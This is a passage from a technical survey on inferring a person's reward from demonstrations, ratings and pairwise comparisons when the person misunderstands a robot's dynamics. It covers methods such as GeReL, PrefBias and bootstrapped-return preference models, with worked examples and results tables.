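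The study also does little to show whether the method can distinguish between users. Each participant's assistant used a model trained on the unassisted play of earlier participants. When the researchers later trained a model on each person's own play, the result was the same. A single model for everyone is convenient for a game designer, but a delivery robot needs to distinguish a customer who fears the ice from a neighbour who doesn't.

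### Correcting misguided demonstrations

Once a robot has learned $T^H$ on tasks with known goals, it can use the estimate to infer what the person wants in a new task. Inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The standard methods assume that the person knows the true dynamics, so a demonstration by someone who misunderstands them can badly mislead the robot. If a user thinks the "up" key moves the robot down, their attempts to reach a target below will take the robot further up, and the robot will infer that they want it at the top.

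Reddy and colleagues tested the remedy in the grid with consistently scrambled keys. They first ran inverse soft Q-learning on known tasks, then passed the estimated $T^H$ to maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method with the same choice rule as above. They judged each learned reward function by how much of the true reward its optimal policy collected. The method found accurate rewards with the learned $T^H$ but failed when it assumed that the user knew the true dynamics. Learning the reward and $T^H$ at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning $T^H$ first.

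This suggests that before a household robot learns what its owner likes, it could ask the owner to steer it through a few exercises with fixed goals, such as driving to a marked spot. The exercises would work only if the owner pursues the set goal and not another one, such as keeping the robot off the carpet. The owner's beliefs about the robot's dynamics must also stay the same between the exercises and the real task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists Reddy and colleagues' method among those that assume people follow a policy that is fixed over time. In Reddy and colleagues' tasks with continuous states, the model of the believed dynamics had at most eight free parameters, and they write that larger models would need better ways to rule out false explanations.

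### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

The joint method in that comparison was a variant of an algorithm from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016). The original algorithm had a different purpose, which was to help a robot that doesn't know the true dynamics $T$ and has no simulator to try things out in. Expert demonstrations contain few examples of bad moves, so the robot can't learn directly from them what a bad move would do. But it can infer something about those moves from the expert's choices. If an expert always drives round a forest, for example, driving through it is probably unreliable.

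The general form of the problem has three unknowns: the expert's reward $r^H$, the expert's beliefs $T^H$ and the true dynamics $T$. Apart from a term for the starting states, the log-probability of the demonstrations is

$$\sum_{t} \Bigl[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\, r^H, T^H) + \log T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Bigr],$$

summed over all steps. The first term measures how well the reward and the beliefs explain the expert's actions, and the second how well the dynamics explain what happened next. The algorithm adjusts all the parameters a little at a time in the direction that increases the sum.

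In their experiments, however, Herman and colleagues set $T^H = T$. Both terms then provide evidence about the same dynamics, and the expert's choices can fill in what the demonstrations don't show. This assumption is sensible for an expert, but it is wrong when the observer is mistaken, because the outcomes then provide no evidence about $T^H$ and only the first term is left to determine both the beliefs and the reward. A robot that still assumed $T^H = T$ could take the observer's error for a fact about the world. For example, it might see the customer avoid the pond and wrongly conclude that its own tyres slip.

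The test was a navigation task on a grid made from a satellite image. A move succeeded with a probability of 0.8 on open ground but only 0.3 in the forest. The algorithm had to learn two reward weights and 45 parameters for the dynamics. It estimated the dynamics and the expert's policy more accurately than two methods that didn't adjust the dynamics to fit the expert's choices, and needed far fewer demonstrations. Its advantage carried over to a second satellite image.

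With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $N$ parameters, solving directly for the gradient takes on the order of $N(|S||A|)^3$ operations, so doubling the number of states requires eight times the work. An approximate solution takes $N(|S||A|)^2$ operations per round. Herman and colleagues kept $N$ small by using one set of parameters for all forest squares and another for all open squares.

### Using ratings to infer beliefs and wishes

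Many people who can't demonstrate a task well can easily rate a robot's performance of it. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, use such ratings to estimate $r^H$ and $T^H$ together, without assuming that either is correct. In their introductory example, a robot vacuum cleaner avoids the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this will give it a low rating for skipping a room. A learner that assumes the owner does know would misread the rating.

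Their method is called GeReL ("generalized reward learning with biased beliefs about domain dynamics"). The robot knows $T$, generates random demonstrations and asks the person to rate each one. The person's reward for a state is a weighted sum of known features, such as "the robot is wet", written $r^H(s) = w \cdot \Phi(s)$. The robot doesn't know the weights $w$, so it represents its uncertainty about them as a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread and a mean $\mu$ that it has to learn.

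For every state and action, the person also has a list of probabilities $T^H(\cdot \mid s,a)$ for the next state. The robot represents its uncertainty about each list with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. Its parameters work much like counts. If an action can end in a spill or no spill, parameters of (2, 8) mean that the robot thinks the person probably puts the chance of a spill at around 20 per cent. With (20, 80), the average is the same but the robot is much more certain.

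GeReL assumes that the person has an expected policy $\pi^H$, which follows from $r^H$ and $T^H$ through a rule like Boltzmann choice, and rates a demonstration by how well it matches. For a demonstration with $n$ actions and a top rating of $g_{\max}$, the predicted rating is

$$\hat g = g_{\max} \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^H(a_i \mid s_i)\Bigr)^{1/n},$$

and the person's actual rating varies normally around it. The expression after $g_{\max}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which keeps long demonstrations from scoring lower just because they are long. Suppose the top rating is 5 and the expected policy gives a robot's three actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.072, its cube root is 0.416, and the predicted rating is 2.1. Without the third action, it would be 4.2. An ordinary average of the three probabilities would give a rating of 3, so the geometric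 mean makes one surprising action count heavily. This fits the finding from the study of self-driving cars that a single late mistake can spoil a plan.

The formula fits other cases less well. If two moves are equally good, neither can have a probability above 0.5, so a robot that makes an ideal choice at every such step will get a predicted rating of at most 2.5 out of 5, even though a real person would have no reason to mark it down. The formula also includes the robot's actions but not their results. If a robot spills coffee with its last action, the predicted rating is the same as if it hadn't, while most people would probably take off a point or two.

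### How the inference works

By Bayes' rule, the ratings determine a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of weights and beliefs in light of the ratings. Computing it exactly is impractical, because each combination leads to a different expected policy. GeReL uses variational inference instead. It chooses a simpler distribution $q$ and adjusts it until it is as close as possible to the posterior. In this case $q(w, T^H) = q(w)\,q(T^H)$, the product of the Gaussian and the Dirichlet distributions. The best $q$ is the one that maximises

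$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log p(\text{ratings}, w, T^H) - \log q(w, T^H)\bigr].$$

Raising this quantity by some amount reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior by the same amount, so GeReL never has to calculate the posterior itself. It repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a number of samples from $q$. Each is one guess at the person's weights and beliefs.
2. For each sample, plan as the person would and work out the policy they would expect.
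3. Use this policy to predict the ratings, and compare them with the real ones.
4. Change $\mu$ and the Dirichlet parameters so that guesses like the ones that predicted well become more likely.

For $\mu$, the change in the last step follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\mu \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\Bigl[\nabla_\mu \log q(w)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{q(T^H)}[\log p(\text{ratings} \mid w, T^H)] + \log p(w) - \log q(w)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

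The factor $\nabla_\mu \log q(w)$ is the direction that makes a sample more likely, and the expression in round brackets is the sample's weight. This weight is high if the sample explains the ratings and is plausible under the prior $p(w)$, the distribution assumed before any ratings were collected. The gradient for the Dirichlet parameters has the same form. Estimates from a limited number of samples are noisy, so GeReL subtracts a multiple of $\nabla_\mu \log q(w)$, which averages zero but fluctuates along with the estimate. This cancels part of the noise without changing the estimate's average.

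Treating the weights and beliefs as independent in $q$ makes the calculation manageable but hides the most important ambiguity. On the frozen pond, fear of slipping and fondness for sand explain a customer's choices equally well, and so does any mixture in which 100 times the slip probability and the bonus for sand add up to 50. In the true posterior, a higher slip probability therefore goes with a smaller bonus. A $q$ with independent parts can't represent this trade-off, so it will tend to settle on one mixture and understate the uncertainty. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that the solution isn't unique. Their only reply to Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result is that it concerns learners who don't know how people plan.

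### Reversed and rotated controls

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL with simulated people on a 7 × 7 grid. One corner had a reward of 5, another had a reward of −5, and every other square's reward depended on its distance from those two corners. The simulated person either had "up" and "down" reversed or had all four directions mixed up ("rotated"). Gong and Zhang compared four methods. Two of them, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and GeReL without belief updates, assumed that the person knew the true dynamics. Each error in the table is a distance from the true values, except for the policy error, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the estimated and the true expected policy.

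| Method | Reversed: reward | Reversed: beliefs | Reversed: policy | Rotated: reward | Rotated: beliefs | Rotated: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 12.61 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Joint estimation (variant) | 16.43 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 17.62 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| GeReL without belief updates | 26.72 | 0.56 | 1.46 | 23.96 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
| Maximum entropy | 23.32 | 0.56 | 1.68 | 28.02 | 0.91 | 1.55 |

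The methods that ignored mistaken beliefs learned roughly the opposite of the true rewards. Their belief error, 0.56 or 0.91, is the distance between the true dynamics and the person's idea of them. GeReL removed about nine tenths of this error in both settings, and the joint estimation variant removed about a third. The rewards were harder to recover than the beliefs. GeReL found the right pattern of high and low rewards, but its reward error was still about half that of the methods that ignored mistaken beliefs.

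Herman and colleagues' original algorithm can't use ratings, so Gong and Zhang wrote a version that can for this test. They attribute this version's larger errors to the soft Bellman equation, which reduces the differences between rewards. The simulated people gave ratings based on exactly the kind of reward and belief that GeReL is designed to infer. The experiment therefore shows that the inference works when the model of the person is right, but it doesn't test whether real people fit that model.

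### Two robots fetch coffee

For the user study, Gong and Zhang needed people with different beliefs about the same behaviour. They showed participants a robot that buys coffee and takes it to someone's office. If it rains, the robot can either get wet or hold an umbrella and risk spilling the coffee. Half the participants saw a humanoid robot and the other half saw a robot on wheels. In the researchers' model, the humanoid was less likely to spill the coffee.

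They recruited 20 people online for each robot and had 12 valid responses per group after removing those who answered too quickly or gave a good rating to random behaviour. Before rating anything, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with the umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
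| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

Participants thought the humanoid was more likely to spill, contrary to the researchers' model, and were more concerned about it getting wet. They then rated seven demonstrations, or eight according to *What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022), a dissertation that also describes the study. In agreement with their answers, GeReL estimated that participants believed the humanoid was more likely to spill and were more concerned about rain. Without belief updates, it estimated that they cared less about the humanoid getting wet. This is probably because people who expect a spill give low ratings to some uses of the umbrella. A learner that assumes people know the humanoid's true skill can explain these ratings only as a lack of concern about the robot getting wet.

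This study is a good illustration of how ignoring beliefs can reverse an inferred preference, but its two groups of 12 are too small to support precise conclusions. Both $p$-values are close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and neither difference is significant if the threshold is lowered to 0.025 to correct for asking two questions.

Gong and Zhang check GeReL's estimates only against the participants' own answers, given as scores from 1 to 5. These scores can show whether the estimates put the two groups in the right order, but they can't confirm a probability or a reward weight. A method that guessed at random would get both orders right one time in four. The participants' "mistake" is also measured against a number that the researchers chose for an imaginary robot, and the robots' appearance may not have suggested that number.

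The robot's shape changed both what people believed and what they wanted, so the design doesn't isolate beliefs, whereas the trial with Elfie and the cliffs did. That trial would be a better test for a method like GeReL, because the learner would have to infer the participants' slip ratings from their routes alone.

### Larger tasks

GeReL estimates a separate list of probabilities for every state and action. On a 7 × 7 grid with four actions, that means 196 lists of up to 49 entries each, or up to 9,604 numbers. A grid ten times as wide and ten times as long would need up to 96 million, unless a designer rules out most of the next states in advance. The number of ratings a person is willing to give doesn't grow with the grid, so on a large grid most of the estimates would stay close to the prior. GeReL must also solve a planning problem for every sample in every round.

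In the dissertation, Gong replaces the lists with a neural network that predicts the next state the person expects, and the ratings with choices between pairs of trajectory segments. The new method, PrefBias, gives a segment the value

$$\sum_t \bigl[r^H(s_t, a_t) + \log T^H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\bigr]$$

and assumes Boltzmann choice between the two values. Unlike GeReL's rating formula, this one takes into account what happened after each action. But it treats an outcome the person thought unlikely as a surprise, not as a danger. With the rewards of the delivery robot scaled by 0.1, a recording of a safe crossing is worth $9.7 + \log 0.5 \approx 9.0$ to the customer who fears a slip, and the sand route is worth 9.3. The customer should therefore choose the sand 57 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if the robot asks before setting off.

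Gong tested PrefBias on five simulated tasks with simulated people. In one, the robot could reach its goal through an icy corridor or a sandy one. It could handle ice but sometimes got stuck in sand, and the simulated person believed the reverse. After 800 comparisons, PrefBias learned to take the icy corridor and did as well as a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, a method that also learns from comparisons but assumes the person's beliefs are correct, learned to take the sandy one. PrefBias also did better than PEBBLE on two walking tasks, though its results on one of them were very uneven. In a version of Lunar Lander with an invisible wind, neither method matched the robot trained on the true reward.

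PrefBias worked best when its prior for $T^H$ was centred on the robot's estimate of the true dynamics. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) also uses a prior on how accurate the person's beliefs are. It estimates an expert's reward and believed dynamics together from recorded behaviour, and reports better results than earlier methods on simulated robots. The learned policy was robust when the prior assumed a very accurate expert. Such priors make sense for experts and for people with small misconceptions. But the customer who fears the ice is very wrong about the dynamics, and a strong prior towards accurate beliefs would lead the robot to explain this caution as a liking for sand.

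### Other ways to separate beliefs from wishes

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reverses Reddy and colleagues' starting point. It assumes that the learner already knows how the person forms beliefs and only has to infer what the person values. Some ambiguity can remain even then, and the paper identifies the conditions under which it disappears. For a robot, the difficulty then falls on whoever has to supply the model of the person's beliefs.

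Another option is to collect feedback under two conditions that share the same reward. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people first demonstrate a task freely and may overlook some of its features. The robot then directs their attention to the neglected features and asks for more demonstrations. The method assumes that people's wishes stay the same while their attention changes. The paper doesn't cover mistaken beliefs about dynamics, but a similar design might work for them. The robot could ask for ratings before and after telling the customer about its tyres, and a change in the ratings would point to a belief about slipping.

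In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a program to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples for which they know the reward, without modelling people's errors. The program came close to the best possible result on an existing benchmark of flawed behaviour, and on simulated robot tasks it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. New users must resemble the people in the training data, and someone has to find out what those people really wanted. If two customers behave identically for different reasons, the program can only go by which reason was more common in its examples. It also predicts only a reward, so a robot that relies on it has no estimate of $T^H$ to help it explain to a nervous customer what they have wrong about the ice.

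## From pairwise comparisons to a reward function

Many people who would struggle to demonstrate a task or rate a robot out of five can still say which of two attempts they liked better. In preference-based reward learning, the robot shows a person two short clips of its behaviour, called trajectory segments, and asks which one they prefer. It then fits a reward function that predicts the person's choices, and uses this function for planning just as it would use one written by hand.

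The meaning of such a reward function depends on how people choose between two clips. They may consider only what happened in the clips, or also what they think would happen next. If they think ahead, any mistaken beliefs they have about the robot affect their answers, and the robot needs some way to keep those beliefs out of the reward.

### One round of questions

Two papers from 2017, one by Sadigh and colleagues and one by Christiano and colleagues, are the usual starting points for this approach. A typical version repeats five steps:

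1. Record segments of the robot's current behaviour, usually all of the same length.
2. Pick a pair for which the answer would be informative.
3. Ask a person which segment they prefer.
4. Adjust the reward function so that it predicts the answers better.
5. Retrain the policy to collect as much of the new reward as possible, and start again.

The robot has to repeat the steps because a better policy takes it into situations that nobody has judged yet. A reward function fitted only to clips of the robot's early, clumsy attempts can be badly wrong about skilled behaviour.

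The fourth step requires a formula for the probability of each answer. Nearly all methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which is noisily rational choice between two options with $\beta = 1$. If $G(\sigma)$ is the score that a person gives segment $\sigma$, they choose $\sigma_1$ over $\sigma_2$ with probability

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-[G(\sigma_1) - G(\sigma_2)]\bigr)}.$$

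A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. The robot doesn't know the person's reward $r^H$, so it calculates the scores with an estimate $\hat r$ and looks for the estimate with the lowest cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid \hat r),$$

where the sum runs over all the answers. The loss is low when the estimate gives a high probability to the choices that people really made.

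Suppose a delivery robot's reward is a weighted sum of two features, steps on sand and steps on ice, and both weights start at zero. One clip shows three steps on sand, and the other shows one step on sand and two on ice. The customer chooses the first. If the score is the sum of the rewards in the clip, the fitting step is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(1 - P)\,(\Phi_{\text{chosen}} - \Phi_{\text{rejected}}),$$

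where $\Phi$ counts the features in a clip, $P$ is the probability that the current weights gave to the customer's choice, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Here $P = 0.5$, and the chosen clip has two more steps on sand and two fewer on ice. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weight for sand rises to 0.1 and the weight for ice falls to −0.1. The clips now score 0.3 and −0.1, the probability of the customer's choice rises to 60 per cent, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51. If the customer then chose the icy clip in the same comparison, the weights would move back by 0.12, slightly more than they had moved before, because the answer would be more surprising. A neural network learns in the same way but adjusts many more numbers at each step.

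### Choosing a pair to ask about

People get tired of answering questions, so the robot should avoid those that would teach it little. Active query selection is the general name for methods that choose the next pair on the basis of what the robot has learned so far. One common approach keeps several candidate reward functions that all fit the earlier answers, and looks for a pair on which they disagree. If candidate $k$ gives the first clip a probability $P_k$, the expected information from the answer is

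$$I = H\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} P_k\Bigr) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(P_k), \qquad H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

for $K$ equally likely candidates. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits and is highest, at 1, for an even chance.

Suppose there are two equally likely candidate reward functions. For one pair of clips, the first candidate gives a 90 per cent chance of a particular answer and the second gives 10 per cent. For another pair, both give 50 per cent. The person's answer is equally uncertain in both cases, but the first question provides 0.53 bits of information on average about which candidate is right, while the second provides none because both candidates give each answer the same chance.

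This calculation is reliable only if the model of how people answer is accurate. When a person's answers are split almost evenly between two clips, the clips may be equally good, or the difference may be hard to see. The Bradley–Terry model treats the clips as equal in value in both cases. If every candidate includes the assumption that the customer knows how well the robot's tyres grip, the robot can't conclude that the customer is afraid of the ice, whichever clips are chosen.

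### Getting more from each interaction

A choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, so some recent robotics work collects comparisons from other kinds of feedback or asks people for more than a choice.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn each correction a person makes to a robot's movement into many comparisons. Their data include 876 corrections from a study in which 120 people watched a robot arm pick up and place objects, and could stop it and change its path. Points on the corrected path count as better than the matching points on the path the robot had planned. The moments before the person stepped in also provide comparisons, because Wang and Fitzgerald assume that each looked slightly worse to the person than the one before. Comparisons from after the intervention were particularly useful for working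 out the person's goal, and those from before it for predicting when the person would step in. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, even for people whose corrections weren't in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the learned values to control a robot.

These comparisons still mix people's wishes with their beliefs. A person who corrects the robot is judging a prediction, because the path they replace never happens. Someone who stops the arm because they wrongly expect it to drop a cup produces the same data as someone who dislikes the route. In Shaheen and colleagues' trial, beliefs about slipping influenced corrections as well as choices. Wang and Fitzgerald compared their method with one that has a separate component for how the person expects the robot to behave, and the method without this component did better. But they had adapted the other method from learning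 policies to learning values, so the result is weak evidence about whether modelling expectations is worthwhile.

A choice between clips also doesn't show why the person made it. If all the clips of the sand route were filmed in sunshine, the reward function may learn to reward sunshine. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ask people to add a reason, such as "avoids collisions". Their method, ReCouPLe, then scores clips mainly on features related to that reason. They report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when the misleading features change, and up to twice the performance on new tasks.

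*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines corrections with speech. A driver who pulls the steering wheel away from a construction zone might want to avoid the cones, change lanes or stay near a puddle. If the driver also says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model estimates which features the remark is about, how their weights should change and how certain the change is. The robot combines these estimates with the correction using Bayes' rule, relying more on the correction when the remark is vague. In simulated driving and manipulation tasks, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70 per cent compared with methods that used corrections alone or combined the two more crudely.

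Reasons make it easier to tell which feature a person cares about. They could also help to reveal beliefs, since "it will slip" expresses a belief, while "I like sand" expresses a preference. But QuickLAP interprets every remark as a change in reward weights, so it would treat a customer's warning about slipping as a wish to avoid ice.

### Three scores a person might compare

So far, the score $G$ has been the sum of the rewards in a clip, known as the partial return. Christiano and colleagues popularised this choice, and most later work uses it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that it poorly describes how people judge behaviour. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. Another shows a car that escapes the same kind of crash and only scrapes the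 wall. The first car has lost no reward yet and the second has lost a little, so someone judging by partial return would prefer the first clip.

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead, which measures how far a segment departs from the best possible decisions. With the sign reversed, regret becomes the cumulative advantage, so that higher is better. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a third score, the bootstrapped return, which adds the person's estimate of what will follow to the rewards in the clip. For a segment of $n$ steps, the formulas are as follows:

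| Score | Formula | Role of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r^H(s_t, a_t)$ | None |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \bigl[Q^*(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_t)\bigr]$ | The person knows the true dynamics and can recognise the best actions |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r^H(s_t, a_t) + V^H(s_n)$ | The person has expectations about the future, which may be wrong |

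$V^*(s)$ is the return of the best policy from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ first and following the best policy afterwards. The difference $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. $V^H(s_n)$ is the return the person expects the robot to collect after the clip ends, and it need not be accurate.

The last two scores are closely related. If every action has a certain outcome, then $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r^H(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$, and most of the terms in the cumulative advantage cancel. What remains is

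$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r^H(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0).$$

When two clips start in the same state, $V^*(s_0)$ doesn't affect the choice between them, so a person with correct expectations chooses the same way under both scores. An experiment can distinguish the scores on such clips only if outcomes involve chance or people have mistaken expectations.

Chance matters because cumulative advantage measures the quality of decisions, while the other scores measure results. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, even though buying the ticket was a poor decision.

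### What the answers can reveal

Even when people do choose by partial return, their answers may not contain enough information to find the best policy. Knox and colleagues give three cases where this happens.

In one example, a robot can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. The gamble is worthwhile if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a perfectly consistent person prefers the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss, so the robot can't tell from these choices whether to gamble. A less consistent person would be more helpful, because the frequency of each choice would show how large the differences in value are.

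The second case doesn't depend on consistency. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches its goal. If it earned 1 point per step instead, the totals for clips of equal length would all rise by the same amount, so every choice between them would have the same probability as before. But the best policy would now be to never reach the goal. In the third case, each clip has a single step, so the comparisons can't reveal how much the person discounts later rewards.

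Cumulative advantage avoids these problems in theory. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited answers about every possible pair of segments, a robot that learns from regret finds the right set of optimal policies. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the segments at the top of the person's ranking contain every optimal action and no others. However, the ranking has to come from someone who knows which actions are optimal.

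To see which score fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a delivery van drives across a 10 × 10 grid. The van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and loses 1 or 2 for each move, depending on the road surface. Participants practised driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

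The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave a typical answer a probability of about 57 per cent, and the partial return model 54 per cent. Neither model predicts individual answers well, but the regret model is clearly better. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position ($p < 0.0001$), so they were considering what could happen after the clip ended.

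The learned reward functions showed the same pattern. With few answers, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the partial return model, and with many answers both always did. The setup favored partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers solely to improve its results. Without that batch, its policies did worse than random driving. However, the regret model takes more computation, because the robot has to estimate how well the best policy would do under every reward function it considers.

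The participants had learned the true rules of the game, and the outcome of every move was certain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people look ahead, but it can't show what they do when their expectations are wrong.

### The treasure grid

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate that situation with a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. Each step gives a reward of −1. Trajectory A goes to the left edge of the grid and has a partial return of −1, while trajectory B goes towards the treasure and has a partial return of −2. A person who compares only partial returns chooses A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73 per cent, even though B makes more progress.

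Now suppose the person compares bootstrapped returns. They think the left edge is a dead end and expect the robot to lose another 6 points on its way to the treasure from there, but only 2 from the end of B. (These end values are illustrative.) The treasure itself is worth the same either way, so it cancels. A scores $-1 - 6 = -7$ and B scores $-2 - 2 = -4$, so the chance that the person chooses A falls to 5 per cent.

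Another person has the same goal but believes that the grid wraps around, so a robot that leaves on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. If this person puts A's end value at −1, A scores −2, and they choose A 88 per cent of the time.

| The person | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores what follows | −1 | −2 | 73% |
| Sees a dead end on the left | −7 | −4 | 5% |
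| Believes the grid wraps around | −2 | −4 | 88% |

Suppose the grid doesn't wrap around. A robot that knows this, and assumes that the person has correct beliefs and compares cumulative advantage, can explain the last person's choices only by a large reward on the left. It will drive to the left edge and keep pushing against the wall. A robot that assumes the person compares bootstrapped return can instead infer that the person expects good things to follow from the left edge. It can attribute the difference to $V^H$ and leave the reward unchanged.

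To find out which explanation is right, the robot can ask people to compare trajectories that end in the same place. If one trajectory reaches the left edge in one step and another takes two, $V^H$ cancels out. Both people then choose the shorter one 73 per cent of the time, whatever they believe about the wall, and the robot learns that each step reduces the reward by 1.

### The Alignment Theorem

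Marklund and Van Roy show that this separation works in general if people satisfy two axioms. The axioms connect choices between short trajectories, which people can make, with preferences about endless ones, which the robot needs to know. A lottery here is a probability distribution over endless trajectories, such as the one from following a particular policy forever.

The reward representation axiom requires that some reward function $r^H$ expresses the person's preferences between lotteries. This means that they like lottery $\ell$ at least as much as $\ell'$ exactly when

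$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\ell}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r^H(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\ell'}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r^H(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\Bigr) \ge 0.$$

The alignment axiom links a person's preferences between short trajectories to the futures they imagine. It requires some policy $\pi$ and some believed dynamics $T^H$ such that the person prefers one short trajectory to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that begins with the first and continues according to $\pi$ and $T^H$ to the lottery that begins with the second and continues the same way. The imagined future can be completely wrong, as long as the starting point doesn't affect how often the robot visits each state in the long run.

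The Alignment Theorem shows that, given these axioms, there are a reward function and a value function whose bootstrapped return determines the person's choices between short trajectories. In any such pair, the reward function also represents the person's preferences between lotteries.

The difficulty with the first part is that the sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite. Marklund and Van Roy therefore subtract from each reward the average reward per step that the person expects in the long run. The expected sum of these relative rewards from any state is finite, and this sum is the value $V^H$. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it spends at a goal and 0 elsewhere, and the person expects it to reach the goal and stay there. The long-run average is 1, so the relative reward is 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. The value of a square is then minus the number of steps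 the person expects the robot to take from there to the goal.

The second part uses trajectories that end in the same state, so the value cancels out and the person's choices among them depend only on the reward. Suppose two reward functions both explain all the choices, and both are scaled so that the best action in any state is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. If they disagreed about some other action, with one giving it 0.7 and the other 0.5, a long trajectory that repeats this action could be compared with an equally long one that consists of 60 per cent best actions and 40 per cent worst actions. The repeated action would have the higher total reward under the first function and the lower total under the second, so the two functions couldn't both explain the person's choice. They must therefore agree everywhere, apart from their scale and a constant added to each step.

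The person's beliefs affect only the value and this constant, and neither changes which lotteries the person prefers. But the constant is harmless only if it applies forever. If the robot's planner stops counting rewards when the robot reaches the goal, an added constant can make the robot avoid the goal, as in Knox and colleagues' example of a robot that earns a point for every step.

### Simulated people with different beliefs

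Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea with two simulated people on a 5 × 5 grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, and expected each move to have a 90 per cent chance of bringing it one step closer. One knew that the walls were solid, while the other thought the grid wrapped around. The first person therefore saw the bottom left corner as eight steps from the goal, with a value of about −8.9, while the second saw it as two steps away, with a value of about −2.2.

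Both people compared random trajectories of length three, choosing by bootstrapped return with Bradley–Terry noise. The learner fitted a reward and a value for each of the world's 25 squares, and recovered the same reward function from both people. However, it needed about 15,000 answers from each person to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards, which is more than eight times the number that Knox and colleagues collected from 50 people.

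The researchers had made the task harder by excluding pairs that ended on the same square. When all the trajectories ended on one square, learning was faster, especially if the person's expectations varied a lot from square to square. A robot selecting queries can therefore choose clips with a common ending, so that beliefs about what comes next don't affect the answers. But the simulated people followed the learner's model exactly, so real people might need to answer even more questions.

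The learner could also be wrong about which score people use. Marklund and Van Roy work out whether it would still find a reward that matches the person's goals, given unlimited data:

| Score the person uses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
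| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return does at least as well as the others in every row. It includes partial return as the special case in which the person expects zero return after the clip, so $V^H$ is zero everywhere.

The "no" in the bottom left corner means that the learned reward depends partly on which clips the robot happens to show. Suppose action $a$ earns 0 and action $b$ earns 0.5, but the robot shows $a$ with an ending that the person values at 1 and $b$ with an ending valued at −1. The clips score 1 and −0.5, so the person chooses $a$ 82 per cent of the time. If this pair comes up often enough, a learner that assumes partial return will conclude that $a$ is the better action. This can happen even if the person's expectations are correct.

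### Do people choose this way?
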